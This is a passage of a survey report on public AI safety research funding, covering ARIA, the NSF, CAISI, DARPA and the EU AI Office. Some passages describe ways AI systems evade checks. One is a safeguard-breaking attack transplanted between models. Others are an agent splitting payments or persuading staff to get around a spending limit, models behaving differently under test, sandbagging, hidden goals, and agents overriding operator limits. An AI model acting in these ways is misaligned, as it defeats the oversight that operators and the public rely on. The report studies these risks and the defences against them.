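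The application pilots have produced more practical results. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of them, and is now working with industrial partners. This is almost exactly what ARIA asked for in the first phase.

#### SAGEflex, a pilot on the electricity grid

An Oxford pilot called SAGEflex is the closest to the grid example. It deals with flexible devices at the edge of the network, such as home batteries and car chargers. Suppose 5,000 households on a local network each have a 7-kilowatt car charger set to start at midnight, when electricity is cheap. Each setting makes sense for the household, but together the chargers would suddenly draw 35 megawatts, which could overload the local cables and cause the network to fail.

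PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists three objectives. The first is a set of test problems of increasing size and difficulty. The second is a software platform for reinforcement learning with many controllers in a shared environment. The third is to extend the platform so that it works with ARIA's gatekeeper and to tell the programme's other teams what a grid application would need.

The main output so far is GradMAP, a 2026 method for coordinating large numbers of these devices while accounting for the network's limits and for uncertainty. In the example, it would have to train the chargers to spread out their demand without exact information about when people will come home. The team has also studied how AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency steady.

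GradMAP is a useful step that teaches controllers to allow for a cable's limit, but it doesn't prove that they will never exceed it. The gatekeeper was supposed to supply that proof. The pilots were going to receive prototypes of the programme's tools in the second phase, but ARIA has cancelled that phase, so the team would have to find another way to test the full design.

ARIA does not appear to have announced a working gatekeeper for any physical system. The theory paper and GradMAP are both at level one. It is too early to judge the cybersecurity work, because a team that started on the planned date of 1 September would have completed only one cycle by early December.

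### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to the approach is that a proof applies to the model and the specification, and the real world may differ from both. Suppose the engineers assume that home batteries fail independently, but a faulty update from the manufacturer switches off 10,000 of them at once. The controller's proof is still valid, but only for a grid where batteries fail independently.

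ARIA accepts the objection. Its call for cybersecurity projects warned that a specification may be incomplete and that the analysis of threats "may omit real-world attack paths". Ammann says it is "genuinely hard" to get these things right for a real system.

The original thesis contained several partial answers. People would review the model, and engineers who were unsure of a probability could give a range instead. A proof would then have to hold across the whole range. That could cover the faulty update if somebody thought to allow for failures that happen together. But if the engineers make the ranges very wide to be safe, there may be no controller for which the proof holds.

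Monitoring could help with unanticipated problems if it triggers an alarm in time, which on a grid could mean within seconds. The backup controller is weaker protection than it seems, because its guarantee comes from the same model. If it also relies on the same batteries as the main controller, both may fail at once.

The objection is less serious in cybersecurity, because a program's possible behaviour is much easier to write down than the weather or the habits of 5,000 drivers. The attackers who test each component also have a direct incentive to find whatever the specification missed. But ARIA's argument covers only what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that work by sending data to a system. It excludes tricked employees, compromised suppliers and misconfigured systems. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not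 prevent most of that cost.

The new focus therefore makes the proofs more likely to be useful. It also postpones the question that made the programme unusual, which was whether people could describe a messy physical system well enough for a proof about it to be useful.

### Good management or the wrong target?

Stopping the machine-learning award was good management. ARIA had spent at most £1 million on preparing proposals, had warned applicants that there might be no winner, and stopped before committing another £18 million to work it expected to become redundant. Applicants had to write proposals of up to 50 pages and find outside backers, but a funder that continued just to avoid disappointing them would waste far more.

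ARIA could have seen the problem earlier. The design always relied on adapting frontier models, so faster progress in those models was bound to reduce the value of a separate team. By April 2025 ARIA was asking applicants to predict how much general improvements in AI would contribute to their results. The assumption that dangerous models would stay contained was even riskier, because it depended on the decisions of AI companies worldwide.

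The decision on applications is harder to defend. A grid operator would still benefit from a controller with a proof, even though a gatekeeper can't contain a model that anyone can download. The second phase would have cost £8.4 million, less than half of what ARIA is now spending on cybersecurity. It would have built on test problems and requirements already produced in the pilots. Without it, ARIA may never learn whether its original idea works.

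ARIA has responded by citing urgency, with Dalrymple arguing that AI will change society sooner than he had expected and that results come faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. ARIA has also said it may open another call for applications in 2027. A team chosen then would have less than a year before the programme ends, compared with the roughly 17 months that teams had under the first plan to turn a pilot into a product.

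## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants

When ARIA put power grids and other physical systems aside in 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had been funding research on such systems for more than two years through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Unlike ARIA, the NSF did not plan a joint product. It paid separate university teams to find ways to guarantee that a system with a machine-learning component is safe, and most of the teams chose to work on robots, vehicles and controllers.

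### What applicants had to promise

The NSF published its call for proposals, NSF 23-562, on 27 February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million, split equally between proposals due by 26 May 2023 and those due by 16 January 2024. The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, and Good Ventures, a foundation that gives largely on Open Philanthropy's advice. Both partners could watch the review process and read anonymous reviews, but the NSF made the decisions. Employees of the two philanthropies could not take part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

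Teams could apply for a Foundation grant of up to $800,000 for up to three years, or a Synergy grant of up to $1.5 million for up to four. Synergy teams had to run experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. The NSF expected to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects at each deadline, which would total $10 million if every grant were the maximum size.

The National Science Foundation asked each team what claim about safety it hoped to establish, whereas the Alignment Project later asked applicants for a list of deliverables. Each NSF proposal had to define "safe" for its system in plain English, list the assumptions about the environment under which the claim would hold, describe a technique for checking the claim, and explain how the team would validate that technique. The NSF returned a proposal unread if any of these items lacked its own labelled section.

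The claim also had to be "end-to-end", which usually means that it covers the whole system. Suppose a delivery robot's camera software misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 100, and the robot brakes as soon as it detects somebody. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and the robot is probably safe. If fog causes the misses, the software may well miss the same person in ten frames in a row. The miss rate is 1% in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to judge whether the robot is safe.

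This is also why the NSF did not consider black-box testing enough. A black-box test checks only how a system responds to given inputs, and a fixed set of tests covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a car that nearly drove into a train. A model trained on ordinary driving data labels the unfamiliar train a billboard, with 95% confidence, and treats it as safe to keep driving. Tests on ordinary driving scenes would not have revealed this error.

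The NSF accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It suggested that teams could instead generate test conditions systematically from realistic but pessimistic environments, and monitor the system once it was in use. In some cases they might also need to inspect a model's internal logic to find behaviour that no outside test would reveal.

Unlike AISI, the NSF stated what would count as success for the whole programme. It would succeed if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment, and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system met a precise specification. This is close to a definition of a safety case, level four on the four-level scale. But the NSF did not say when developers would be able to do this or for how many systems, and its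 grants did not go to those developers.

The NSF would not fund research on securing systems against adversaries. This exclusion is a reasonable way to narrow the problem for a warehouse robot, but it matters for language models because users try to make public chatbots misbehave every day.

### Two rounds of awards

The NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, with $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than it had planned. It does not seem to have published a similar announcement or a total for the second round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine software with physical machines, lists two second-round awards that run from October 2024 to September 2027. One funds work at Purdue University on testing and repairing self-driving cars in near-collisions. The other pays Cornell and Georgia Tech to combine controllers that rely on a model of the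 system with controllers that learn without one. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* puts the university's share at $400,000.

The rest of the second round has to be inferred from a programme meeting in February 2025, where 21 grant holders gave short talks, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Eleven of the talks match first-round projects, including two talks on the same project. The other ten are probably from the second round. The table sorts first-round projects by the NSF's summaries and the others by the titles of their talks, so the second column is an estimate.

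| System studied | First round | Second round (probable) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and control systems | 8 | 7 |
| Image classifiers | 1 | 0 |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |

Some of these projects could go in more than one row. Li and Zhu's project, counted under image classifiers, has also covered language models that take images as input. Even so, about 70% of the projects involve machines that move or systems that must be kept stable.

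The call did not require this. It also covered general-purpose models, and the NSF mentioned ChatGPT when it announced the first awards. But requiring teams to specify safety precisely and list their assumptions favoured those working on systems that engineers already know how to specify. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of the February meeting, notes that most grant holders came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines. The organisers had to invite extra researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing to fill the gap.

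The largest grants went to practical experiments. At the University of Pennsylvania, Rajeev Alur, Dinesh Jayaraman and two colleagues have a Synergy project to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. People will write the rules in a logical language and use pictures to show the robot what a phrase like "don't spill the water" means. According to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the team will also create situations in which the robot is likely to fail, and test it in a mock kitchen. Jayaraman hopes his mother could have such a robot at home within ten years.

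### From a walking robot to a linear system

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, also at Pennsylvania, won a first-round Foundation grant with Benjamin Recht at Berkeley. Their project shows that even good research can lead to a published result far from the original promise.

GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists "a mathematical guarantee on the end-to-end safety" of its two-phase process among its impacts. Before deployment, engineers prepare the system for uncertainties they can foresee, such as how slippery a floor will be. After deployment, the system monitors for problems nobody foresaw, and engineers use what it finds in the next design.

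In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), Matni said that by "end-to-end" they meant this loop from design to use and back, whereas others mean the full system as opposed to its components. They planned to test it with a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue task in unpredictable terrain and weather. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said. That is sensible for a robot in a field, but the loop only works if early failures are tolerable. Researchers disagree about whether that condition holds for testing and correcting frontier models.

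#### The method

The main result so far concerns the design phase. Engineers often train a controller in simulation under randomly varied conditions so that it will cope with the real world. This method, called domain randomisation, works well in practice, and the team wanted to know why and how much data it needs.

Engineers start with a system whose behaviour depends on unknown numbers, *θ*. They run experiments, estimate *θ* from the data, and work out a set *G* of values that are still plausible. *G* shrinks as they collect more data. They then choose a controller *π* with a low cost *J*(*π*, *θ*) in one of three ways. The assessments in the table come from Matni, Pappas and Recht (2025), *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.

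| Design | What the engineers minimise | With little data | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | The cost if the estimate of *θ* is exactly right | Unreliable | High, if the controller keeps the system stable |
| Robust control | The highest cost for any *θ* in *G* | Reliable | Too cautious |
| Domain randomisation | The average cost over all *θ* in *G* | Reliable | High |

Certainty equivalence can send a robot that has drifted off its path even further away. The engineers estimate the strength of its steering motor and set the controller to correct the whole error in one step. If the motor is really 2.2 times as strong as estimated, the robot overshoots and ends up 20% further from the path, on the other side. The next correction increases the error again. Robust control avoids this by designing for the strongest plausible motor, but then the robot corrects itself too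 slowly if the motor has ordinary strength.

#### The result and its assumptions

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, by Tesshu Fujinami, Bruce Lee, Matni and Pappas, states its finding in its title. "Sample efficient" means the method makes good use of limited data. The paper's example is a system of three quantities. At each step, each quantity grows by 1% and gains 1% of its neighbours' values. Without control, the worst combination of errors grows by about 2.4% a step and doubles in about 29 steps. The controller must keep the errors small without using too much effort.

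The analysis depends on several assumptions:

- The system is linear, so doubling the error and the correction doubles their effects.
- The cost is the sum of the squared errors and the squared effort.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution that does not change.
- The unknown numbers stay fixed, and the controller can see the system's full state.

A walking robot breaks the first assumption every time a foot hits the ground, because the force on the leg jumps. A low cost is also not quite the same as safety, because squared errors add up smoothly and set no limit that the robot must never cross.

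This is useful theory about a method engineers already use, and it is at level one. It falls short of the promised guarantee, which would also have to cover the second phase, when the robot meets things nobody foresaw.

Some of the project's other papers are closer to that. One, by Charis Stamouli, Lars Lindemann and Pappas, uses conformal prediction to steer around moving obstacles. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Researchers record its errors for 99 earlier pedestrians and sort them from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 40 centimetres. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, its error will be 40 centimetres or less with a probability of at least 95%. The robot can leave that much room without anyone needing to understand how it makes its predictions. The guarantee no longer holds if the first 99 pedestrians were adults on foot and the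 next is a child on a scooter.

### What the public can read

Grant holders' annual and final reports cover what they have done, who took part and what they published. The NSF shares these reports with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, but it commits to publishing only each team's short summary, called an outcomes report. The two philanthropies will therefore know more about the results than American taxpayers, who probably paid for most of the research.

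No outcomes reports from these awards seem to be public yet, and most are not yet due. A three-year project that started in October 2023 would have until late January 2027 to submit one, and a four-year project would have another year. Arizona State University's $750,000 award for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* is due to end on 30 September 2027, as are the two second-round projects on CPS-VO.

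The annual meetings have been more informative. The NSF required grant holders to attend, and the 2025 meeting produced a public agenda, slides from several teams and the report by Alur and colleagues. Outsiders can tell from the slides that Matni and Pappas had got as far as linear systems by early 2025. AISI could hold similar meetings and publish the materials at little cost.

The National Science Foundation lists the programme as archived. Both deadlines have passed, and there is no named successor. Alur and colleagues argued for a new research programme on AI safety that would bring together people who study how humans use AI, machine-learning theorists, builders of large models, and specialists in formal verification. They thought government funding was especially worthwhile because companies find it hard to make money from safety. The NSF still funds some related work through other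 channels. OpenGrants lists a $349,875 award to the University of California, Santa Cruz, for research on safe AI in addiction recovery and mental health support.

### Whether guarantees for robots carry over to language models

Only three of about 21 projects study generative AI, which would matter little if the methods developed for robots also worked for frontier language models. Some probably carry over, mainly those that restrict what a model can do. Proofs about how the model itself will behave are much harder to transfer.

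Consider a drone that must not hit a ceiling three metres up. If it can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, a drone rising at speed *v* needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. It is safe as long as its height *h* satisfies

*h* + *v*²/4 ≤ 3

At 2 metres per second, the drone has to start braking by the time it is 2 metres up. A controller that always brakes in time will keep the drone within this set of safe heights and speeds forever. Control engineers call this forward invariance, and according to Alur and colleagues, their field has traditionally defined safety this way.

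To get that guarantee, engineers needed a definition of failure, a short list of quantities to measure, and an equation to predict what happens next. They have none of these for a language model that answers medical questions or writes software. The relevant state could include the whole conversation, the user's intentions and every file the model can edit. Nobody has an equation for how close a conversation is to causing harm or how long it would take to stop.

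The researchers at the 2025 meeting could not agree on a single definition of "safety", but they agreed that it depends on context. One of their examples was a robot that spills water, which is less harmful in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs care. A language model operates in far more contexts than such a robot, and often can't identify which one it is in.

#### Guarding the actions

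The best argument for transfer is that engineers can sometimes control a system without understanding it. A first-round project at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina is based on Simplex, an established design with a simple, trusted backup controller. This backup is much like the fallback in ARIA's original plan.

A similar approach could work for AI agents. Suppose a company lets a language model handle its invoices. A small program could check every payment and block any over $500 that a person has not approved. The company can verify that program completely, and the limit will hold whichever model it uses and however that model behaves. Alur and colleagues suggest building formal verification into how agents work, for much the same reason.

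But the program guarantees only what the rule covers. The model could split a $5,000 payment into ten smaller ones, or write a persuasive email asking an employee to approve it. The company could add a daily limit to deal with split payments, but dealing with the email is harder because it requires a rule about which emails are misleading. Alur and colleagues ask how to define safety for an agent's use of outside software, how to guarantee it, and whether that is "conceivably feasible".

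#### Guarantees about the model

Conformal prediction is another good candidate, since it doesn't require access to the predictor's internals. A hospital could use it to decide when a model's answer is too uncertain to show to a doctor. But the method assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Alur and colleagues call statistical methods "brittle" when conditions change and warn that such methods may miss rare events. A frontier model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, in which case even carefully collected calibration data will not resemble real use.

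Formal verification of the network itself avoids that problem but has others. Researchers have used it on small networks, such as a well-known family designed to stop drones from hitting other aircraft. Verification typically checks that a tiny change to the input leaves the output the same. This makes sense for a sensor reading, but adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that ought to alter the answer. Size is also a serious obstacle, and Alur and colleagues report that strong bounds are difficult to get for large language models in practice.

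The programme's own work on language models gives some idea of what is possible. Zhao (2025) presented a bound for models that researchers make by merging. They train several copies of a model on different tasks, then add all the changes to the original. For each task *i*,

*ℒ<sub>i</sub>*(merged model) − *ℒ<sub>i</sub>*(copy trained on *i*) ≤ 2*L<sub>i</sub>C*(1 + *ε*)

Here *ℒ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's loss, a measure of its errors on the task. *C* limits the size of the changes, *ε* reflects how much they interfere with one another, and *L<sub>i</sub>* describes how sharply the loss can vary near the trained model. If the changes are small and mostly independent, merging can't hurt performance much.

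This is a real guarantee for a language model, but it concerns performance on a task. A small rise in average loss could come entirely from dangerous answers to a few unusual requests. Zhao also described an attack in which researchers broke a model's safeguards, then transplanted the altered regions into a normal model. The normal model's safeguards then failed, even in languages the attack had not used. Control engineers can sometimes prove things about a system's parts and combine the proofs, but in this attack a transplanted part was enough to make the whole model unsafe.

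Harvard's first-round project had promised "solid theoretical assurances" that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour. Its talk at the 2025 meeting, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking", was about the hidden signals meant to identify AI-generated content. Proofs that something cannot work are useful, but they are not the assurances the NSF announced.

USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) describes a planned University of Southern California study of language models that will draw on the control methods that keep machines stable in unpredictable environments. The engineers want to build statistical guarantees into a model's training objectives and to correct the model through a series of targeted interventions. They will need to find something in a language model that serves the same purpose as a drone's height and speed,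 and then show that keeping it within limits prevents harm that people care about.

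## The US standards centre CAISI and the defence research agency DARPA

The NSF paid universities to do research, whereas the US AI Safety Institute planned to do much of its own. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, released the institute's strategic vision.

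According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practices and support the people and institutions working on it. It would test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and carry out and coordinate technical research. The announcement gave no quantities or deadlines.

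The institute delivered some of what it promised. NIST lists a pre-release model test done jointly with the British institute, and a second public draft of one set of guidelines.

### From safety to standards

In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes a new list of tasks. CAISI's products are still mostly tests, guidance and research, but on different subjects.

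| Product | Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Advanced models, for "potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons; comparisons of US and adversaries' systems |
| Guidance | Evaluations and ways to reduce risk | Measuring and improving security; voluntary industry standards |
| Research | Technical research on AI safety | Joint research with industry on using and securing commercial AI |
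| International work | A network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology |

The most important change for alignment is from "potential" to "demonstrable" risks. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps people find security flaws, but demonstrating that it will misbehave once people can no longer check its work is much harder.

CAISI also has to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Nothing on its list of tasks specifically covers an American model that accidentally developed a hidden goal during training, though that would pose much the same technical problem.

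By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies systems far more capable than people. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

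The centre's budget has not grown either. It has been $10 million in each financial year from 2024 to 2026, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on Granted AI, a website for grant seekers. That is less than a third of what the Alignment Project had for its first round.

### What the centre has published

Most of the centre's recent public work consists of evaluations of particular models and guidelines for evaluating models. The models NIST names in its summaries of this work all come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The centre may well have tested American models under its voluntary agreements without publishing the results.

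The guidelines are more useful to outside researchers. One of them, NIST AI 800-3, addresses how much a model's score on any test indicates about its performance on questions that were not in the test. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

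Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 chemistry questions right and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. The best estimate of its generalised accuracy is also 80%, but the 200 questions are now only a sample, so there is a margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The model's true accuracy on questions like these could easily be 5.5 percentage points higher or lower. Another model that scored 84% on a different 200 questions might be no better.

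NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can give a more precise estimate of the uncertainty. A simple version assigns each AI system an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance with one of difficulty 2. Fitting the formula to several systems' answers helps evaluators tell whether a low score comes from a weak system or hard questions. The results can be misleading if the method's assumptions are wrong, for example if some questions have no correct answer.

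Alignment researchers could use this, although none of it answers a question about alignment. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate training raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Distinguishing a gain of that size from chance would take about 3,400 questions per model if the two models answered different questions. Adding questions would not solve the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

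An average score can also hide how predictable a system is. An AI agent that completes 80% of its tasks might always succeed at the same ones, or it might fail at any task one time in five. A company could avoid giving the predictable agent the tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the other's work. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents Princeton University researchers' findings on agent reliability to the centre, in response to a companion guideline on automated tests.

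#### A guideline for when agents disobey

The centre's work comes closest to alignment in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The guideline is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. Actions that a hacker tells the agent to take don't count. Control incidents are therefore similar to the failures that worry alignment researchers.

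The three agencies adapted existing cybersecurity guidance into ten voluntary practices for handling an incident, from preparing for one to reporting it. A developer should be able to notice unexpected activity, stop it, keep the evidence, and check that the agent is properly contained before restarting it.

This explains how a developer can respond to a misaligned agent, but not how to build an aligned one or recognise one that is hiding its goals. It could still support part of a safety case. The debate safety case has to show that a few errors will not lead to disaster, and a well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would help.

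The guideline also asks developers to notify the government and share information publicly, but does not require them to. If they did, and the centre published the reports, researchers would have some evidence on the disputed question of whether serious failures tend to show up first in mild forms.

### DARPA's search for guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) usually funds research in phases with measured targets. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) is about predicting what an AI system can do. When it introduced the programme, DARPA (2024) pointed out that a chatbot's users have no guarantee of a correct answer. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee a system's capabilities and explain when and why they will or will not appear.

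*Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the Swiss university EPFL's notice of the call for proposals, lists three levels at which DARPA wants to predict what a model can do: a specific problem, a class of problems and a "natural class". In multiplication, for example, a theory at the lowest level might predict whether a model can multiply 347 by 82. At the next level, it might predict how often the model correctly multiplies a three-digit number by a two-digit number. A natural class would presumably be a broader family of problems, grouped by how the model solves them.

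AIQ uses separate teams to make such predictions and to check them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, mathematicians and other theorists lead one set of teams, while computational and behavioural scientists on the other teams test the theories at scale.

The division makes sense because a test can disprove a guarantee but can't establish one. Suppose a theory implies that a model will get at least 95% of those multiplications right, but the model gets only 900 out of 1,000. That shortfall is too large to be bad luck, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must be false for this model. If the model gets 960 right, the result is consistent with the theory, but the theory could still fail on another kind of problem. The gap between prediction and observation is also a natural measure of progress that an outsider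 could check.

Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces that the software company will receive $3.7 million under one of the evaluation contracts to evaluate AI systems for the programme and develop a toolkit called MAGNET.

Guaranteeing that a model is capable does not show that it is aligned, since a model that can certainly write secure software may still deliberately leave a flaw in it. But if AIQ could explain why an ability fails to appear, it would help with the sandbagging problem that Bergemann and colleagues studied, because evaluators would have a reason to suspect a model that scored far below what the theory predicted.

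### An AI agent that explains other models

AIQ also helped fund research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. People do most of this work by hand, which is slow. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to do some of it and then examined how to tell whether the agent's explanations were right.

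In one of their tasks, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 18 of the model's attention heads and sorted them into six groups by function. For example, some heads detect which name appears twice, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

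Haklay and colleagues told their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, which heads to study but not what they did. For each head, the agent went through a cycle:

1. It examined the results of the previous experiments.
2. It wrote down three to five possible explanations.
3. It chose new experiments to tell them apart, such as replacing the head's output with what the head had produced for a different sentence.

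When the agent was satisfied, it gave a final explanation. Claude then grouped the heads by function, and GPT-5 judged which of the published human explanations matched each of the agent's explanations. The team repeated this for six published analyses.

The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but so did a much simpler system that received one fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single attempt. The team then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

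Some of the human explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary pieces of text, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have scored lower, even though its answer may have been better.

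Claude had also memorised some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it listed the heads involved in the Mary and John task by number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised answers too. On other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible explanation because researchers have studied only a few such behaviours.

To test whether Claude was just reciting from memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Accuracy hardly changed when the shuffled share was 70% or less, but fell substantially above that. A system relying entirely on memory would have done equally well throughout, so Claude must have been using the results to some extent.

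#### A test without human answers

The team then tried a test that does not need human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their internal numbers should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The size of the change therefore gives a distance between them. Let *A* be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and *B* its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score, a standard measure of how well something fits its group, is

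(*B* − *A*) / max(*A*, *B*)

A head with *A* = 0.20 and *B* = 0.25 scores 0.2. Scores near 1 indicate clear groups, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Task | Random groups | Human researchers | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small (18 heads) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small (8 heads) | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
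| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B (64 heads) | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On this test the agent beat random grouping but usually did worse than people, and its results varied a lot between runs. Even its best run was poor on LLaMA-7B, the largest model tested. That is discouraging for using such an agent on frontier models, though an agent built on a newer model than Claude Opus 4.1 might do better.

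The swapping test also has a large gap. It can show that two heads behave alike, but not that the agent has described their function correctly. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

I would put the paper at level one of the four-level scale. It doesn't guarantee any capability, but AIQ depends on good measurement, and the paper is a useful warning about a common way of measuring. The warning also matters for plans to automate alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues proposed testing agents on projects too recent to be in the training data. That would prevent an agent from reciting the answer, but it could still lose marks when the human researchers were wrong.

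It is unclear how much credit AIQ deserves, because the team thanks nine funders, including the Israel Science Foundation, the European Research Council, Hyundai and Coefficient Giving.

### AI Forge and the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with CAISI and the NSF. Adversarial robustness, which the NSF had excluded from its own safety grants, is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

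DARPA set up the programme under the name AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting research guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), came out in June. It has 15 challenges for university teams, five on each subject, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

Several of these overlap with alignment research. One interpretability challenge is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an agent ordering spare parts misreads a unit of measurement in its first week, and the depot runs out of parts five weeks later. Investigators would need reliable records and a way to test whether the early mistake caused the shortage.

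Another challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research better than the people checking them. DARPA says this requires scalable oversight, among other things, and wants ways to "combine uncertain human and AI judgements into credible assessments". Bowkis and colleagues consider that problem unsolved and central to automated alignment research.

DARPA also uses "control" more broadly than AISI does, to include alignment, meaning getting a model to pursue the right goal. It wants evidence that people can set limits on a system and correct it.

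#### Projects of six months

Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, says in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) that the teams will work in "6-month venture cycles", which should produce demonstrations, prototypes and early software. DARPA and the NSF will provide the base funding and approve projects. University teams will also get computing power and credits for using frontier models. A non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the calls for proposals.

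DARPA does not seem to have published a total budget. Granted AI gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, but DARPA has not confirmed it.

Universities were interested, and DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the programme's forum, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The first cycle has since closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and a later version of the site adds a fourth subject, AI assurance. As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners, so the programme's main public product is its list of challenges.

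Access to frontier models could still make AI Forge unusually productive. Many academic teams have to work on small or old models, as Haklay and colleagues did. A team with free use of a current model might take a promising method from level one to level two within a single cycle. The companies also helped choose the challenges, which may make them more willing to adopt the results, but DARPA has not announced that they have committed to doing so.

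Six months is very short for some of DARPA's goals, such as groups of AI agents that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failures. In that time, a university team could show that a particular defence stops certain attacks, but it could hardly show that no attack will ever work. DARPA also says it will judge success partly by whether it creates a "durable public-private partnership", but it doesn't say how long the partnership must last or how many methods the partners must use.

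## The European Union's AI Office and research programmes

Developers have a legal duty to cooperate with the EU's AI Office, whereas American developers let the US centre test their models under voluntary agreements. The Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported a reply from Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament. She said the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model would become mandatory from August 2026.

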